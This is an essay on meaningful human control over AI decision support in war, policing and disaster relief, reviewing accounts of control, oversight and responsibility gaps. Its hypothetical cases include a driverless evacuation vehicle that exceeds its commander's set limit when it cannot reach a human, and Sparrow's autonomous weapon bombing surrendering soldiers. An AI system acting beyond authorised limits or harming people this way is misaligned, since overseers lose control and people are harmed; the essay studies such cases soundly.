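# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decision Support in War, Policing and Disaster Relief

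## What AI decision support is, and what human control over it means

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person a prediction, ranking or proposal to act on, without carrying out the action. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, police forces use them to identify faces in camera footage, and rescue services use them to choose which damaged buildings to search first. A recommendation is any output that someone has to accept, change or reject, and the reviewer is the person who does this. The reviewer is there to keep the decision human. Keeping the decision human requires more than the reviewer's presence. It requires what is usually called meaningful human control, meaning enough control for the decision to reflect human moral reasons and for a person to be fairly answerable for it.

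Militaries have used decision support since the 1970s, long before current AI, and the early systems relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which anyone can redo. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets. This lets them process drone video, phone intercepts and satellite images together, but it often leaves users unable to tell how a given input led to a given output.

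Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs of decision support systems by function. Some describe a situation, such as by flagging a vehicle in an image, some predict events, such as where enemy troops will move, and others prescribe a course of action or nominate a target. One system may do several of these, and the mix affects how many mistakes people can catch. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, summarises a session at a 2023 summit on military AI. There, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales observed that people later in the process can still notice a false detection in a satellite image, whereas a machine that selects actions leaves "significantly less human buffer".

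Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is the common term, but they point out that it presupposes a benefit, and that in many cases the software appears to diminish the human role.

### Support systems and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support partly by when each is used in targeting. Autonomous weapons operate only during an attack, while decision support can be used earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and later, when they assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person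 believes the output and acts on it.

The protection in decision support comes from the person who makes the decision, and it shrinks as that person does less. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. If an operator in manual mode fires at every selected target, the results are the same as in auto-fire mode, after a short delay. Blanchard and Bruun call decision support used this way a "de facto" autonomous weapon. The operator can still refuse to fire, but this helps only if the operator refuses when the software is wrong.

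None of this makes decision support a bad idea in itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, accepts in a submission to the UN that such tools may help reduce harm to civilians if people design and use them appropriately.

### A target, a face and a map

A target nomination is a list entry that identifies a person or place and gives grounds for suspicion. In one method that Blanchard and Bruun describe, software compares data on someone's habits with data on people whom the military already suspects, and flags the person if the two correlate. The reviewer must judge whether the target is lawful and whether an attack would be proportionate. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage anticipated. A correlation is not enough to settle either question.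 In the summit session that Woodcock summarised, Neil Davison of the ICRC said that even correctly detecting that someone is carrying a weapon does not establish whether attacking that person at that moment would be lawful.

Face-matching software starts with a photograph, such as a frame from a shop camera. It turns the face into a string of numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, and returns the closest candidates with similarity scores. A score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A search for the ten closest faces will return ten even if the person in the photograph was never in the database. A detective then has to decide whether the top candidate is a lead worth checking or someone who only looks similar.

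To make a damage map, software compares satellite or aerial pictures from before and after an earthquake, grades each building from undamaged to destroyed, and colours the map to match. With estimates of how many people live in each area, it can also rank the sites for search. A coordinator with six teams and two hundred red squares on the map has to choose where to send them. Because the pictures are taken from above, a building whose ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof may look undamaged.

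All these reviewers work with incomplete information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that no software can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do, and that data about combat are scarce. The detective does not know how many other people look like the man in the frame, and the coordinator does not know who was at home. They all have little time. A target may move within minutes, a suspect may leave town, and most people trapped under rubble can survive a few days at best. Stress makes it harder to weigh a machine's output calmly. Nobody can undo the harm from a mistake, whether it is a death, an innocent man's nights in custody, or the time a rescue team lost digging in the wrong street. In rescue work, delay can also kill, so the coordinator can seldom play safe by holding back.

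An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, argues that when time is short and decisions are often irreversible, a late human override is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's error. Those same conditions are usually given as the reason to keep a human at the last step. The article's argument is a strong objection to a veto in the final seconds, but a much weaker one to checks that people make earlier, when they still have time to look.

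### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of these arrangements refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The usage goes back at least to 1965, when a review of AI for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the version adopted in the weapons debate. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human on the loop oversees, and can override, a weapon that can do both by itself. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input.

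These terms describe only a person's position relative to the loop. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited, and a Human Rights Watch (2013) briefing on US policy used the same classification. The terms are even less useful for decision support. Every such system has a person in the loop by definition, so "in the loop" does not distinguish a careful review from a careless one.

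In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) calls for the Pentagon to drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. He argues that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the device on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The terms also set no threshold for the quality of human involvement, draw attention away from the people who shaped the system earlier, and poorly describe how people and machines work together. The missing threshold seems the most serious fault, since a better diagram could at least partly fix the others.

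It also affects policies that sound strict. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) grants that the restriction may have ethical value, but objects that it seems to treat the mere presence of an authorising human as the central safeguard.

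### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a doctrine note from his ministry two years earlier had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as legal if the controlling system could apply the rules of war.

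The campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (April 2013) that a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. The group asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why anything or anyone came up as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013), the group explained that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

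UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each use of it. The phrase is still used in diplomacy. In November 2026, a UN conference gave its experts two more years to work on autonomous weapons but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the ICRC again called for rules that preserve meaningful human control, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

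The idea of meaningful human control was extended to decision support as reports accumulated of systems such as the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender. The extension was small, since an operator's need to know why a target was selected applies at least as well to a list of nominated targets as to a missile. Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for Article 36 in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, now ask states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. DiNapoli instead wants the same standard to govern the Pentagon's use of AI from the development of targets onwards, and he thinks American practice already applies it in a disjointed form.

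Some specialists doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" suits AI decision support. At the summit session that Woodcock summarised, the lawyer Klaudia Klonowska objected that "control" implies a human who stands above the machine and judges independently, when the influence of each on the final decision is impossible to separate. She added that the word encourages a yes-or-no answer, though a reviewer with five hours is in a quite different position from a reviewer with one. Both objections are fair to the way many people use the phrase. They are weaker if control comes in degrees and belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines, which is roughly how philosophers have come to define it. Their tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts, and their tracing condition requires the outcome to lead back to someone who understood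 the system and their own moral role.

### Misplaced trust and the kinds of responsibility

Reviewers can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject output they should rely on, which is called algorithm aversion. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, calls these over-trust and under-trust, and discusses them alongside biases in the data and institutional pressures, which affect the reviewer at the same time.

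A reviewer's rate of agreement with the software does not show how often they accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and two reviewers each accept 90. One rejects the ten wrong ones, while the other rejects ten at random, which on average means rejecting nine right recommendations and one wrong one.

When a wrong recommendation is approved and someone is harmed as a result, people who ask who was responsible may mean causal, moral or legal responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm, including the reviewer who approved the recommendation, the engineer who set a threshold and the clerk who entered an old address. Moral responsibility is narrower and belongs to those whom others can fairly blame, which normally requires that they could have known what they were doing and could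 have done otherwise. Legal responsibility is whatever consequence a body of law attaches to the event, such as a conviction, damages or a duty of the state to make amends, and it can fall on an organisation as well as a person.

One of the three often applies without the others. A reviewer may cause a death without deserving blame for it, and a state may owe compensation where no individual did wrong. The software can be a cause, but the law does not let people pass their duties to it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, but that does not settle which humans are responsible. When so many people are involved at so many stages, it may also seem that nobody can fairly be held morally responsible for a harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

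### Real and nominal control

In an invented case that illustrates these distinctions, an army's software nominates a warehouse as an ammunition store, with a confidence score of 93 per cent. The nomination is based on a satellite image that is nine weeks old, and forty displaced families have moved in since it was taken. The captain on duty has thirty more nominations to clear before midnight. Her screen shows the score, the coordinates and an approval button. She checks that the coordinates fall inside the permitted area and approves the nomination, and the log records her name and the time.

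She would have done the same if the warehouse had been full of shells, because nothing on her screen would have looked different. Her control is nominal, meaning that her approval exists on paper but would not have stopped a wrong recommendation. If the strike goes ahead, she is one of its causes and a court may question her. It is much less clear whether she deserves the blame, or deserves it more than whoever gave her that screen and quota.

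Suppose the same captain has the date of the image, a drone picture from that afternoon, fifteen minutes to decide, and the authority to hold the strike without asking anyone. She sees cooking fires in the yard and children by the loading doors, and she sends the nomination back.

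## Deciding what human control has to achieve

The captain who sent the warehouse back had a kind of control she lacked when her screen showed only a score and a button. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what that control consists of. Some look for it in the whole arrangement of people and machines, others in the person at the screen. They disagree partly about its purpose, which can be to prevent wrong decisions or to ensure that somebody can fairly answer for them. An arrangement may do well at one and badly at the other.

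A strike that goes right shows the differences between these accounts better than one that goes wrong, which people could use any of the accounts to criticize. In a hypothetical case, software proposes an attack on a rocket launcher under trees in an orchard at two in the morning. The lieutenant on duty reads the summary, sees a high score and approves the attack after 30 seconds. He does not know which sensors the software used, how old the data are, or what it tends to mistake for a launcher. The strike destroys the launcher and harms no civilians, because the orchard is otherwise empty.

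### Guidance control

The most influential account draws on the debate about free will. In the 1990s the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible for an everyday action. It requires the process that leads to the action, which they call the mechanism, to be responsive to reasons. This means that a person acting through that mechanism, if given a strong reason to act differently, would recognise the reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. The mechanism must also be the person's own.

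Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, agree that she ought to go out, and still be unable to. She lacks guidance control because the mechanism behind her actions does not respond to a reason she herself accepts. A brainwashed person also lacks guidance control, because somebody else put his mechanism there, even though it may respond to reasons well enough. To own a mechanism, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they must have good evidence for believing this. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, because she chose the coin knowing it was random.

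The theory does not require a free will that stands outside the chain of causes, which is partly why *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from it. The theory bases responsibility on how the mechanism behind a decision works, and a machine can be part of that mechanism. If responsibility depended instead on a uniquely human power of uncaused choice, handing any part of a decision to a machine might end that responsibility.

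### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza had mainly considered the mechanism through which people act as processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin by expanding it to include the operators, the interface and the software together. They draw on the view that human thinking extends into tools.

They then restate responsiveness to reasons with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true and justified belief is not yet knowledge. The belief must also follow the truth, so that the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Suppose that some viewers see Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final, go to make coffee, come back to see him serve for the match, and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing the previous year's final between the same two men.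 Federer later wins this one too. The viewers are right and had good grounds, but they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. A targeting method tracks the presence of children at a target if two statements hold:

- If children were present, the method would report them.
- If no children were present, the method would not report any.

The method need not be infallible, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose. The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond both to the facts and to the moral reasons those facts give people, so that it would behave differently if people had reason to call off the attack.

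A good record does not prove that a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs it was trained on. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf. The orchard strike may also have been right by luck. If the software reacts to any long vehicle parked under branches, the lieutenant would have approved an attack on a farm trailer just as quickly. The arrangement tracked what mattered if the software recognises launchers and would have flagged fruit pickers asleep under the trees.

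The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be in no state to control the car when it crashes, yet we blame him because his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The tracing condition extends this idea from one person at different times to many people at different stages. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

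The lieutenant does not understand the software, but the account does not require him to. Suppose the colonel who brought it into service knows what it confuses with launchers, has restricted it to areas where such mistakes are unlikely, and accepts that people will blame her if it goes wrong. The strike then traces back to her. If the software also tracks the right things, the strike meets both conditions, even though the lieutenant who approved it did not understand the software. However, the account presents tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so it is better at showing that control is absent than that it is present.

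*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) similarly concludes that no human has to direct every drone's movement in a swarm used for crisis management, provided that people and institutions control matters such as the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications. This is a sensible way to run a swarm, but it also makes it easy for an organisation to name a colonel as the person in control when the colonel doesn't really understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise this danger and cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time. A general may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires it.

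### Whose reasons, and which

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose, so they may belong to a commander, a designer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, since the weapon serves her reasons. Her control would make her responsible for the attack, but the attack would still be wrong.

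The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and it can rest on a mistake. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The lieutenant's motivating reasons might be his desire to destroy the launcher and his belief that the orchard is empty. If fruit pickers are asleep there, their presence is a normative reason to hold fire. Software that tracked only his motivating reasons would recommend the strike. It would have to track normative reasons to warn him about the pickers.

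Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. An addict, for example, acts on strong motives but cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the same reading. This reading seems right, but it changes the verdict on the unlawful attack. Under it, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition because it ignores facts that count against the attack, and it would be perverse if that failure excused the commander.

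The solution is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible, and Veluwenkamp has a separate argument for this. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everybody. If saving a life is a reason for the operator to hold fire, it is equally a reason for the designer. No moral reasons then belong to the operator in particular, so the fact that a system tracks them cannot show that the operator is the person responsible. One could reject those theories, or go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility. Tracking then concerns only whether the recommendation would have changed if the relevant facts had, which an organisation can test without first agreeing on whom to blame.

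### What the person at the screen needs

Other accounts start from the operator. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, looked at how armed forces already use weapons and asked what makes human control over them meaningful. They name three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
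- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Thirty seconds can be enough time for meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to have meaningful control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Article 36's button-presser makes no such judgement. The lieutenant is closer to the button-presser, because although he made a conscious decision, he could not have explained what made the attack lawful.

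The lieutenant might reply that others had done the checking. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff and lawyers who approved it, and that they remain responsible for their part. But such reliance must not become blind trust, and it requires that other people have made a judgement. The lieutenant's approval was the last step in a human decision if analysts had confirmed the launcher before the proposal reached him, but he had no earlier human judgement to rely on if the proposal came straight from the software.

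This account is realistic. It rejects the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's demand for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", because commanders have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. But a standard drawn from accepted practice may loosen as practice does. If 30-second approvals became routine and uncontroversial, it would be harder to object to them under this standard.

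Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out more fully what the person needs. They write about high-risk AI in general. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person does this effectively only with all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
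- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through, which takes a clear head and sustained attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role is there for.

A broken stop button gives a person no causal power, and neither does the chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

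The lieutenant may well have had causal power, if a rejection would have stopped the strike, and nothing suggests that he had bad intentions or wasn't thinking clearly. But he lacked epistemic access, so he had no means of recognising a wrong strike. His oversight was therefore ineffective, even though this strike was right.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that effective oversight consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. An officer who fully understands a proposal but approves it to beat another unit's tally is fully responsible for the decision but useless as a safeguard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop such people, but suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

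Under the equation, responsibility requires knowledge, so the lieutenant seems to escape blame by not looking. The drunk driver example shows how to avoid this conclusion. If the drone pictures were one click away and the lieutenant left them closed, his responsibility traces back to that choice. If his screen offered nothing to open, responsibility traces back to whoever gave him that screen. The difference between the accounts matters in practice here, because tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and a lazy officer with good documentation may qualify. That standard seems fair for assigning blame, but it is too weak as a safeguard because unread information cannot lead anyone to stop a strike.

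### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that armed forces with increasingly autonomous machines should stop asking for meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. An enemy can jam the link that intervention depends on, and a machine that waits for a person loses the speed that made it attractive. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had in mind instructions fixed in advance, like patients' directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a military doctrine in which the commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

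Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier under fire. It offers three routes. The commander picks one with partial cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle cannot get its message through and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and they present the vehicle's behaviour as what one would expect from a good human subordinate.

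For an evacuation this is reasonable, since waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But the limit stopped applying when the vehicle could not reach a human, which would be alarming in a weapon. Accountability is also weaker than it looks. Hepworth and colleagues assign it to the team and the unit, and they argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment. The programmers and commanders in the earlier example form such a chain, yet none of them can answer for the weapon.

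Applied to the orchard strike, the idea of command shifts attention from the 30 seconds to the orders given beforehand. If a commander had told the system to nominate only launchers, only away from houses and only on images less than an hour old, and the proposal stayed within those limits, the strike carried out the commander's intent and the lieutenant's approval added little. Without such limits there was no command either. Decision support fits mission command badly in any case, because in mission command a person sets the aim and a subordinate finds the means, whereas here the machine picked the target and a person went along with it. The dispute is also partly about wording, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required direct intervention and would count much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command as control.

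### Control with nobody watching

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that weapons must be under control, but that this does not require anyone to watch or approve an attack as it happens. He thinks control depends on the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. His example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when farmers are off the fields, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. The weapon then extends the commander's will, even if nobody can recall it after launch.

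Wood also objects to the tracking condition. He says he controls the thermostat in his office even though it does not respond to moral reasons. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit, he has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. If he forgets to turn it up, he still controls the thermostat, although he has used it badly.

This counts against the idea that every device must respond to moral reasons. It counts much less against applying the requirement to the whole arrangement, which includes the man who sets the thermostat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can be read either way. They say that current weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require, which sounds like a demand on the weapon itself. But they also allow that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may remain under control if it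 has its own lanes. Keeping a crude anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers achieves control in much the same way.

Wood criticizes decision support more strongly than autonomous weapons, calling it the archetype of a "will-offloading" system. The software gives its answer first, which frames everything the reviewer thinks afterwards, and a reviewer who trusts the software more than themselves stops using their own judgment. By this standard, the lieutenant had no control over the attack. If a commander had instead sent an autonomous weapon into the same orchard and understood the weapon's limits, the attack would have been under human control even though nobody approved the shot.

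Wood anticipates the objection that someone also sets the parameters of target-nominating software. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance, because there will be no later chance, while the user of decision support gets involved only after the software has produced a result. Waiting until then is tempting but unnecessary, because a commander can set limits for a nominating system with the same care. Wood also grants that design and training affect whether such software improves a soldier's judgement or replaces it. Still, his contrast suggests that adding a reviewer carries a risk, because the people who set the limits may be less careful if they expect someone else to catch the errors later.

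### Good results with nobody deciding

If the whole arrangement responds reliably to the right reasons, perhaps no person needs to decide at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. The paper is about AI and humanity in general, and it argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. By that definition, an army that wants to destroy launchers and spare farmers is in control if its system reliably does both, even when the lieutenant decides nothing.

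One answer is that good results are weak evidence, as the husky example shows. But the objection still applies to a system that really would have flagged the fruit pickers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still deny that such a system was under meaningful human control if no human understood it and accepted responsibility for it. They compare it to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. Suppose software that always chooses the option with the fewest deaths one day kills someone unjustly. The rule may be a good one, but it does not establish who owes the family an explanation. Responsibility depends on who understood and chose, which cannot be determined from the number of deaths.

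This reply requires a person who can answer for the strike, and the colonel, who understood and restricted the system, can be that person. It does not show that the lieutenant exercised meaningful control in his 30 seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, ask for more. They want humans to remain the "fail-safe actor", who keeps a malfunction from doing harm, the "accountability attractor", who can bear responsibility, and the "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent takes the decision. They would require a high level of human control by default and permit less only for weapons and uses on which states agree. The lieutenant's name is in the log, but he would not have caught a malfunction and he hardly exercised moral judgement.

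The main question is whether killing someone without any person's judgement wrongs the victim, even if the attack is lawful and a careful officer would have ordered it. People who believe it does have grounds to insist on a real human decision every time, even from a reviewer who does not improve accuracy. Others will want to know the requirement's drawbacks. If reviewers made the results worse, more civilians would die to uphold a principle that did not benefit them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* accepts that human judgement is not always better than automated performance. The disagreement matters less in rescue work, where few people would feel wronged if software correctly sent the diggers to their street first. It matters more in policing, because a man under arrest can reasonably expect the officer to know why.

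## Settling who answers for a decision before the system is used

When police arrest a man because of a face match, he may want someone to explain the decision and, if it was wrong, to take the blame. That person can be hard to find because the detective relied on the software, the engineers never saw the case, and the chief who bought the system took no part in the arrest. Organisations can do much to settle who is responsible before anyone is arrested, but they first need to know what makes blame fair.

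### Knowledge and control

The usual conditions for blame are control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, it seems, John must have been aware of what he was doing, of its moral significance and of its possible consequences. If he thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else.

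A detective who arrests the top candidate from a face search may not know that the database photograph is twelve years old. Her mistake resembles John's, but reviewers usually know more than he did. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who realises that an action may well be wrong can deserve blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is not her fault. A detective who knows that one lead in five is wrong knows that she risks arresting the wrong person, even if she cannot tell whether this lead is one of the wrong ones.

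Haste makes it harder to find anything out. In the 1990s Jeroen van den Hoven, who later helped to formulate the tracking and tracing conditions, argued that haste could remove a computer user's responsibility altogether. Rooksby (2009) reconstructs his argument in *How to be a responsible slave*. It concerns people who have to decide at once, without outside help, using a system that may contain errors and whose workings they cannot inspect. If they have good reason to trust the system and no means of checking its output, van den Hoven calls them "epistemically enslaved". They cannot think the matter through for themselves or justify their decision to others, so he concludes that they are not morally responsible if it ends in disaster.

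Rooksby thinks this excuses far too many people. Everybody relies on experts they cannot check, and by a similar standard she would be enslaved to her mechanic. Time pressure is the main difference in van den Hoven's cases, but it does not force anyone to believe a computer. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that her screen shows as clear. She may still believe her eyes but act on the screen, because the system is usually right and she has no time to resolve the conflict. Her defence is then that deferring was reasonable, not that she had no choice. Others can examine that defence, for instance by asking how reliable the system had been.

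Both of them discuss a case in which French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Rooksby allows that the officers may have an excuse for believing the car was stolen. But the computer had not told them to shoot, and if they had less deadly options, they must answer for what they did with the false information. This seems right, because haste can excuse a mistaken belief without excusing a drastic response to it. For example, a detective with a doubtful match and ten minutes to spare can usually ask questions instead of making an arrest.

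Under stress, people can lose control of a system even when they know what to do. As Air France Flight 447 crossed the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over. The plane then stalled. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but one of them pulled it up, probably in panic. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the warnings made things worse. The nose eventually rose so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower it, the reading became valid again and the voice called out "STALL". The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

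Panic like this reduces blame, though people whose job includes emergencies cannot plead stress every time. How much blame they deserve depends largely on whether their training and equipment gave them a fair chance to cope. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, so the people who decided how pilots would train are partly responsible for their panic.

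Designers can also remove control by leaving the reviewer no real choice. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. The software offered each group six, four, two or one of the six possible responses. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the final crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the options, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. The result is still a problem for anyone designing a review, because accuracy improved only in the single-option group.

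### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the reviewer has an excuse, one would expect to find somebody further back who does not. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn there may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can justly answer for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
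2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operating manual specifies how the machine will behave, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
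4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to answer for it, and nobody else has more.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he expected the responsibility gap to widen.

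He discussed human reviewers in a footnote about software that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software was meant for places that had no expert, and with an expert available "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He overlooked that software can also save an expert time, but the difficulty he identified affects much decision support. If an army buys targeting software because there are too many buildings for its analysts to examine, the captain who approves the output cannot examine them all either.

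The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in a 2007 article, also called *Killer Robots*. He imagines that an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers and a court must decide whom to try. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they no more control a machine that learns than parents control children who have left home. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies that respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could decide to blame the commander anyway, but it would risk punishing her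 for something she could not control.

Sparrow thought that having a human approve every attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, but that a version of it would return whenever the human relied on earlier decisions by AI. For example, a fighter pilot might fire at an aircraft that the display has wrongly marked as hostile.

Both arguments depend on the machine being unpredictable, which is only partly true of decision support. Many such systems do not learn in use and change only when they are updated. Their owners can measure how often they are wrong, but nobody can predict the individual errors.

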